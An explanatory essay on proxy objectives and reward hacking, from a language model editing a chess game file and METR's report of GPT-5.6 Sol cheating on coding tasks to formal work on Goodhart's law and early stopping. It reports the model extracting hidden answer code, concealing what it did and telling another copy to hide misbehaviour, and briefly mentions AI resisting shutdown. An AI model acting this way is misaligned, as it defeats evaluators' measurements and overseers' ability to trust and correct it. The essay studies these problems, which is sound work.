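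AlphaGo and KataGo can affect a game only by placing stones, passing or resigning. Language models can often do much more, because developers let them run commands on a computer. Suppose somebody tells a language model to beat a chess engine, and the game is stored in a file the model can edit. The model might get a winning result by editing the file instead of playing better chess. A victory rule that checks only the recorded result would count this as a win.

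Evidence from such a test would be hard to interpret because the experimenter controls much of what makes interference likely. The experimenter could encourage it by telling the model to win by any means, or forbid it by telling the model to play only legal moves. If the engine is too strong for the model to beat, interference may also be the only way to succeed. A high rate of interference would show that the model can interfere under those conditions, but not how often it would do so against an ordinary opponent or with clearer instructions.

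Similar problems have already made a test of programming ability difficult to score. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

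The model sometimes improved its results by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task prohibited, which METR counted as cheating. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts:

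| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The way a tester counts cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (4 out of 6) if the tester discards the attempts where it cheated.

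Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can satisfy the scoring program, which is the victory rule of the test. Counting it as failure measures how often the model solves a task by permitted means, but may underestimate what it could do if it had no opportunity to cheat. Discarding the attempts removes more evidence from some tasks than from others. In this case it left METR without data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which helps explain why the confidence interval extends to more than a year of continuous work.

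METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research abilities. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review the report before publication, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

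The objections about instructions and environment apply here too. METR thinks the prompts in its test setup and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Its definition of cheating also covers two kinds of behaviour that deserve different responses. When a model exploits a fault that nobody mentioned, the designer may have left something out of the rules. But adding more rules may not help if the model uses a method that the task already prohibits.

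Misunderstanding the task also doesn't explain some of the model's behaviour well. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed what it had done. OpenAI reported that, among other incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These incidents were not necessarily part of the time-horizon test, but a model that tries to hide its behaviour has probably not mistaken it for what the developer wanted. METR therefore warned that fewer visible problems in a future model could be a bad sign, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection.

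### Treating an objective as evidence

A designer who cannot list every omission could instead build a program that allows for them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a program should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what its designer wants. The reward shows which behaviour the designer considered good in the situations where the designer planned to use the program, but it gives much less evidence about situations the designer never considered.

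The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages walking on grass. The robot later encounters lava. If it optimizes the reward as written, it may walk straight across, because the reward contains no penalty for lava. The paper's method has the robot infer which rewards the designer might have intended, given that the designer chose this one for an environment without lava.

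The method describes a route by its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and scores it by a weighted sum, as Shannon's formula scores a chess position. The designer's true weights are w, and the designer writes proxy weights w̃ for a training environment. The method assumes that designers are more likely to choose proxies that produce good behaviour there, judged by the true weights. With Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible w is

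```
P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)
```

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy. The vector φ̃ contains the average features of the routes that the proxy produces in training, so w·φ̃ measures how good those routes are under w. The number β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have chosen, so a set of weights doesn't become more probable just because it gives every route a high score.

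Suppose the designer can choose between two proxies. In the training environment, one makes the robot take six dirt squares to the target, and the other makes it take four squares, three of them grass. Each step subtracts 1 point. The robot initially assigns equal probability to grass having no extra penalty and to each grass square subtracting another 2 points. The designer chooses the proxy that produces the all-dirt route.

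If grass carries an extra 2-point penalty, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −10. With β = 1, the designer would choose the first proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. Without the penalty, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the designer would choose the first proxy with probability 12%. After seeing the designer choose it, the robot raises its probability that grass carries the penalty from 50% to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or 89%. With a less reliable designer (β = 0.5), the robot would raise it only to 77%.

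The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation. No route in the training environment crosses lava, whichever proxy the designer chooses, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w). The probability of each possible lava weight therefore doesn't change, and the robot can't conclude from a zero in the proxy's lava entry that lava is harmless.

The robot still needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and each step costs 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes eight steps on dirt. The robot considers three equally likely lava weights:

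| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −14 | +2 |
| 0 | +6 | +2 |
| +20 | +26 | +2 |
| Average | +6 | +2 |
| Worst case | −14 | +2 |

If the robot maximises its average reward over the possible weights, it crosses the lava, because this gives the same answer as using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, so it takes the detour.

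They also tested a version in which the proxy relies on a misleading measurement. The robot has two sensors that agree about every kind of terrain in training. In the test environment, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that follows the proxy literally walks to the lava if the proxy relies on the wrong sensor. Under the new method, the robot takes into account that the training results would have been the same if the designer had relied on the other sensor, so it goes to a target that both sensors identify.

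Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran these tests on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots using the new method entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. The task was harder for both kinds of robot when the proxy depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier has no label for lava and may call it a target.

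Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impractical, because the robot would have to work out the best behaviour for every proxy the designer might have written. One approximation uses only a sample of proxies. Another treats the routes that the actual proxy produces in training as demonstrations by the designer and infers the reward from them. In this second method, β sets the assumed number of demonstrations. Both approximations still require planning, which is easy on a small grid but can be very hard in a complex environment.

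Planning for the worst case also depends on what the designer counts as zero reward. Suppose that under one possible reward, action 1 is 5 points better than action 2, and under another it is 1 point worse. If action 2 always counts as zero, action 1 has a worst case of −1 and the robot chooses action 2. If action 1 always counts as zero, action 2 has a worst case of −5 and the robot chooses action 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several of these zero points, or baselines, and found that the average features from training worked best. They suspected this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the best baseline may differ elsewhere.

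A cautious robot also misses good opportunities, because it would avoid an unfamiliar square even if the square held a pot of gold. In the table, it gives up a possible 26 points because it cannot rule out −14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer, and so learn whether the square was dangerous.

The method can also fail if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one. The original version considers only weighted sums of features. If the features are the red, green and blue values of each square's colour, there may be no weighted sum that describes what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows more complicated rewards, as long as the program has a prior probability for them and can approximately update it from evidence. Somebody still has to supply a set of rewards that includes a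 good one.

The inference also assumes that a designer's mistakes are random, which would not hold in Wiener's war game because he expected the people writing the rules to consistently underestimate the damage of nuclear war. The method would help if cities had never been at risk in the training games, because the machine would then treat their value as unknown. But if the designers had watched the machine sacrifice cities in training and kept the rules anyway, the machine would infer that they probably found the sacrifice acceptable.

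## When maximising a proxy damages the goal

Many flawed proxies help a program up to a point. Counting material makes a chess program stronger, even though it sometimes makes the program miss a checkmate. Researchers have tried to state in general terms when maximising a proxy starts to do damage. Some of their results are theorems, but these rest on assumptions that board games only partly meet.

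### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually shorten this to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect. Its examples include wind speeds and school tests, but each mechanism also occurs in board games.

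*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from random error alone. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, the options that score highest tend to be overrated as well as good. Suppose a chess program has 30 equally good moves, and its evaluation of each has a random error with a standard deviation of half a pawn. On average, the move it picks will look about one pawn better than it is. This does no harm if the moves are equal, but if one is slightly better, the program will often miss it.

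*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy reaches values outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. In most chess positions, the higher the ratio of a player's material to the opponent's, the more likely that player is to win. But the ratio is highest when the opponent has only a king left, which includes the drawn ending of king and two knights against king.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Chess players who bring out their pieces efficiently tend to have many legal moves and to win. But a program can gain legal moves in other ways. After both sides move the king's pawn two squares, White can move the queen to h5. If Black's reply didn't affect White's options, White would then have 39 legal moves, compared with 27 after the usual knight move to f3. The 12 extra moves are worth 1.2 pawns in Shannon's formula, but Black can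 bring out pieces while attacking the queen.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent with a different goal that exploits the proxy. The program that beat KataGo steered games towards rings of stones that KataGo's network wrongly evaluated as safe. This attack was also extremal, since such rings were rare in KataGo's training. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together.

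The harm from random error depends on how often the error is very large. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyses increasingly extreme selection on a proxy equal to the true value plus an independent error. If large errors are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution, harder selection keeps finding better options. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. If the error has much heavier tails than the true value, the highest-scoring options owe their scores almost entirely to error. As selection becomes harder, the average true value of the selected options then rises at first but later falls back to that of a random choice.

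Choosing the position with the highest proxy score is, on average, at least as good as choosing at random if the proxy's errors are independent of the true value. KataGo's errors were not independent, because it overrated exactly those positions in which it was about to lose a ring of stones. With errors like these, choosing by the proxy can be worse than choosing at random.

### A model with limited resources

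A proxy can also do harm without any random error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that measure some features perfectly and leave out others. In their model, people value several features of the world, and the true value rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and raising a feature uses limited resources. A program changes the world step by step to increase the proxy.

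Their main example is a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a true value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the true value rises to 20, when all four equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each, and the true value falls to 14.1.

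Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines the model with a smaller example. The features are happiness, x, and beauty, y, and neither can be negative. The true value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. The limit on resources is

```
2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20
```

so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much as the one before. The best state has equal amounts of both, with x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and a true value of about 6.64. The proxy is highest when beauty is zero and x = log₂ 19, which makes the true value about 4.25.

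Suppose a program starts with 3 units of each and gives up beauty only when it has to:

| Happiness | Beauty | True value | Beauty lost per extra unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 11.3 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 19 |

The program gains the first 0.58 units of happiness without losing any beauty, because the starting state leaves some resources unused. After that, each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, and the program ends 1.75 below where it started.

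A program that starts with 2 units of each has a starting value of 4. It can raise happiness to 4 without giving up any beauty, which brings it to the third row of the table, worth 6. It then continues to the last row and ends at 4.25, only slightly better than where it started.

### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the program settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. Suppose the proxy includes happiness but not beauty, and beauty is above its minimum. The program could reduce beauty slightly and use the freed resources to increase happiness. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

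The theorem does not specify how long this takes or whether the result is bad. To show that it is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. For any chosen level of true value, the set of states that reach it within the resource limit, ignoring the lowest levels of the features, must be bounded and include its own edges. Roughly, a program that keeps moving in one direction must eventually run out of resources or make the world worse than the chosen level.

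They proved that compactness holds exactly when leaving out any feature can push the true value below any level, provided that the feature can fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in Neth's example, the program would end with 4.32 units of happiness and a true value of −5.68. It would have given up 10 more units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness.

Compactness fails if a trade remains worthwhile however much is traded. In another of Neth's examples, the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y and the limit is x + y ≤ 5. The program can exchange each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true value.

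Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for two reasons. It is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if a neglected feature can fall far enough. The program that starts with 2 units of each feature satisfies compactness and still ends better off. It is also too strong, because it rules out any true value that has a lower limit. If every state is worth at least 0, features can fall forever without leaving the set. But rescaling the true value in the first example to lie between 0 and 1 would not change which states are better, and maximising happiness would be just as harmful.

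He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one feature that the proxy leaves out is above its lowest level.
- *Actual Balance*: some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its lowest level at the start, and every possible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the start.

Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. It holds in the example because the best state includes 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance implies that maximising the proxy leads to a worse state than the starting one. It holds if the program starts with 3 units of each, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails if it starts with 2 of each. Both conditions can hold even when there is a worst possible outcome, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so it doesn't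 require exact numbers for true value.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If a world without beauty would be worse than the present one, it is not surprising that a program that eliminates beauty makes things worse. The condition still gives designers something definite to check, since they can often judge whether losing a feature completely would be worse than doing nothing.

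Neth also calculates that maximising happiness, the proxy, loses 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 in true value compared with the best state. If working out the true value and maximising it would use up less than 2.39 in the same units, doing so would be better than using the proxy.

In the resource model, a program can increase one feature without reducing another while resources lie unused, as in the first step of the table. Once it reaches the resource limit, it can increase one feature only by reducing another. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model leaves no room for gains that require no sacrifice, such as a more efficient design or a deal that benefits both sides. The objection is partly right, because in practice somebody at the limit may find a way to get more from the same resources.

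### Features as means to winning

Board games fit this model poorly. The model assumes that people value each feature in itself, but the designer of a chess program wants it to win and cares about material and mobility only because they help. At the end of an Othello game, neither player has a legal move, so the winner's mobility is at its lowest level in the kind of position the designer wanted. If mobility is the feature the proxy leaves out, both of Neth's conditions fail.

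The limit on resources also fits chess poorly, since material and mobility usually rise together. It fits Othello better, where discs and mobility conflict, but the opponent affects both, and no fixed budget determines how much of one a player must give up for the other. Compactness fails in any game where a loss is the worst possible result.

A model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, is closer to this situation. It has a waiting state, a stepping stone and a goal. At each step, a program in the waiting state that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the stepping stone, which costs 1 point. From there it can move to the goal, which earns M points and returns it to the waiting state, or it can stay on the stepping stone and lose another point. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a program that always moves on earns an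 average of

```
ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.97 points per step
```

Now suppose the designer rewards the stepping stone with 5 points because it leads to the goal. A program that stays there earns 5 points per step, while one that moves on averages 1.03 because it spends most of its time waiting. So the program stays, and under the true reward it loses 1 point per step, the worst average possible. Any reward for the stepping stone above 0.99, about 1% of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

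Maximising a proxy can damage the goal when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly but the proxy, a stepping stone towards it, is not. Marklund and colleagues give two examples from Atari games, in which programs had learned their rewards from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the program stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the program moved back and forth below the window where a suspect was hiding.

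A chess program that received points on every turn for being a queen ahead could similarly put off checkmate, because checkmate would end the supply of points. Rewarding only changes in material, as in the shaping theorem, would remove this incentive, since the program would get no points for staying ahead.

A program can also acquire such a reward from an expert's choices. Suppose an expert compares pairs of chess moves and picks the one in each pair that gives better winning chances. A common learning method treats these choices as evidence of the reward each move earns immediately, but they reflect the reward the expert expects to follow. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons between single moves, the method learns the expected future reward of each position and treats it as the reward for being there. The program would then earn points for every turn it spent in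 a winning position.

The paper acknowledges that its main theorem covers only the three-state example. The theorem shows how a small mistake can cause a large loss, but the paper leaves open how often this happens in more complex environments.

### When two rewards can conflict

In the models so far, a program maximises a proxy completely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether increasing a proxy could ever reduce the true reward, even slightly. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

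```
J₁(π) < J₁(π′)   and   J₂(π) > J₂(π′)
```

where J₁ and J₂ are the average totals under the two rewards. In other words, the rewards disagree about which policy is better.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The table lists the reward for each room in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen:

| True reward | Proxy | Can they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
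| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

The last row resembles a chess program that counts every piece as 1. It would prefer two pawns to a queen.

Both cases without a conflict depend on the robot choosing a definite set of rooms. In the first row, suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but the true rewards are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if random policies are allowed, two rewards can avoid conflict only if they rank all policies in the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same total. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not prevent conflict.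 If the program chooses from a finite list of policies, however, there is always some less trivial pair of rewards that cannot conflict.

The definition is strict because one pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if no training process would move from one policy to the other. In chess, it shows only that material and winning can conflict, which was already clear from the smothered mate. It doesn't measure how often a program that pursues material will run into that conflict.

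### Why performance can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often maximising a proxy lowers the true reward in small artificial problems, including grids up to 14 squares wide and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward and mixed it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then trained policies with increasing pressure to maximise each proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. This percentage depends on how they generated the problems, and designers don't create proxies by mixing rewards at random, so the figure can't be used as the failure rate of real proxies.

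The decline in true reward has a geometric explanation. A policy visits each state and takes each action there with a certain frequency, and its total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. All the possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat sides. If the directions that increase the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a program that starts inside the solid improves both by moving straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a side, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. If it continues to increase the proxy, it will meet more sides, and the true reward may start to fall at any of these turns.

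In Neth's example, the resource limit is curved, but the pattern is the same. The true value rises until the program reaches the limit, then falls as the program moves along it.

This explanation leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop when

```
increase in proxy / distance moved  <  sin(θ) × length of the proxy's reward vector
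```

In Neth's example, the proxy has length 1 and points 45 degrees away from the true value, so the threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71. The program first increases happiness alone, gaining 1 unit of proxy per unit of distance. Once it reaches the limit, each further unit of happiness reduces beauty by 1.5 units. Moving along the limit therefore gains only 1/√(1 + 1.5²) = 0.55 units of proxy per unit of distance, which is below the threshold, so the program stops. The true value is then 6.58, the highest it reaches on this path.

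In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Like the cautious robot's behaviour in inverse reward design, it is based on the worst reward that the designer considers possible, so it often stops optimisation while the true reward is still rising. It also offers no guarantee if the designer underestimates the angle. The calculation needs the frequencies of states and actions, which a program can only approximate in a game as large as chess.

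### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

A proxy may be reliable for ordinary behaviour even if it is not close to the true reward everywhere. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a good proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*, such as the way people normally drive. They define reward hacking as maximising such a proxy and achieving less true reward than the base policy.

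In one test, a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which normally goes with shorter commutes. Other tests covered simulated pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a language model trained on human feedback and a small grid. In every case, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when a program maximised the proxy, and the program earned less true reward than the base policy.

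Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy as the program's behaviour moves away from the base policy. They proved that this can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. If r is the correlation and each gain is measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the definition of correlation gives a bound of the form

```
gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ) / r
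```

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the program's frequencies of states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is zero if the frequencies are the same and infinite if the program does something that the base policy never does. The part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can contribute at most the square root of χ² to the gain.

Suppose the proxy gains 0.8 and χ² is 1. If r is 0.8, the true reward gains at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. If r is only 0.5, the lower limit is −0.13, so an improvement is no longer certain. If r is 0.8 but χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.5.

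Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions, but this can miss large changes in which states a program reaches. In chess, for example, a program might change only one move in the opening and spend the rest of the game in positions that the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in the frequencies of states improved the true reward in all their environments, while penalties on action probabilities were hard to tune in some of them.

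Penalising unfamiliar play can discourage good moves as well as bad ones. If the base policy had come from human chess games, the penalty would have discouraged the moves with which AlphaZero surprised grandmasters, along with any mistakes that people would not make.

OpenAI measured the effect of distance on earlier language models, from around the time of GPT-3. People's judgements are expensive, so developers train a *reward model* to predict them and use its predictions as a proxy. A simple way to maximise the proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The distance from the original model's behaviour, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, is then

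```
ln n − (n − 1)/n
```

in units called nats. Choosing from 64 answers gives about 3.2 nats. In tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. To get that far by choosing the best answer, it would have had to generate about 60,000.

Karwowski and colleagues cite later experiments in which the decline was less steep when the reward model was larger or had more training data. None of these figures is a reliable guide to current models. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that proxies and intended goals still diverge, but METR did not measure how the cheating changed with the amount of training.

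### Changing, combining and abandoning proxies

In the resource model, the damage comes from pursuing one fixed proxy for too long, so a designer could change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest regularly comparing how much true value each feature adds for the resources it uses. The proxy should then include only the features that add the most and the least, and the program should hold the others constant. They proved that, under compactness and some further assumptions, this leads to the best possible state. In Neth's example, when happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, the same resources produce four times as much beauty as happiness, so the program should shift resources to beauty until both reach 3.32.

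Neth objects that designers use proxies because they cannot measure everything they value, but this method requires them to measure every feature and know how much each one matters in every state. It also requires the program to leave unmeasured features unchanged.

The objection is weaker in board games. A program can compute its features from the board, and finished games show how much each feature matters at different stages. Logistello and Iago both changed how they evaluated positions as a game went on, though sudden changes can cause the blemish effect.

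Using several proxies at once can also help, as it did in Pandemic, but Neth points out that they may all omit the same thing. Go programs illustrate both possibilities. The adversary that beat KataGo with cyclic attacks seldom beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, so a second program might often have exposed KataGo's mistake. But people have beaten all three programs with cyclic attacks, and an adversary trained against them all at once could search for positions that all three misjudge.

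Neth's least demanding suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse and then look for a better one. The designer needs to know only whether the true value is rising or falling. Even this can be difficult, because the harm may be delayed or have another cause. Stopping may also be difficult if the program is an AI system that resists being switched off.

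Designers can test whether a game-playing program has become worse by having new versions play old ones, but small declines are hard to detect. In a match of 2,500 games without draws between equal players, chance typically moves the result by about one percentage point, so a fall from 50% to 48% would be barely distinguishable from chance. The choice of opponents matters more. KataGo became superhuman while it still misjudged rings of stones, and ordinary matches gave its developers no reason to stop because the opponents did not build those positions.
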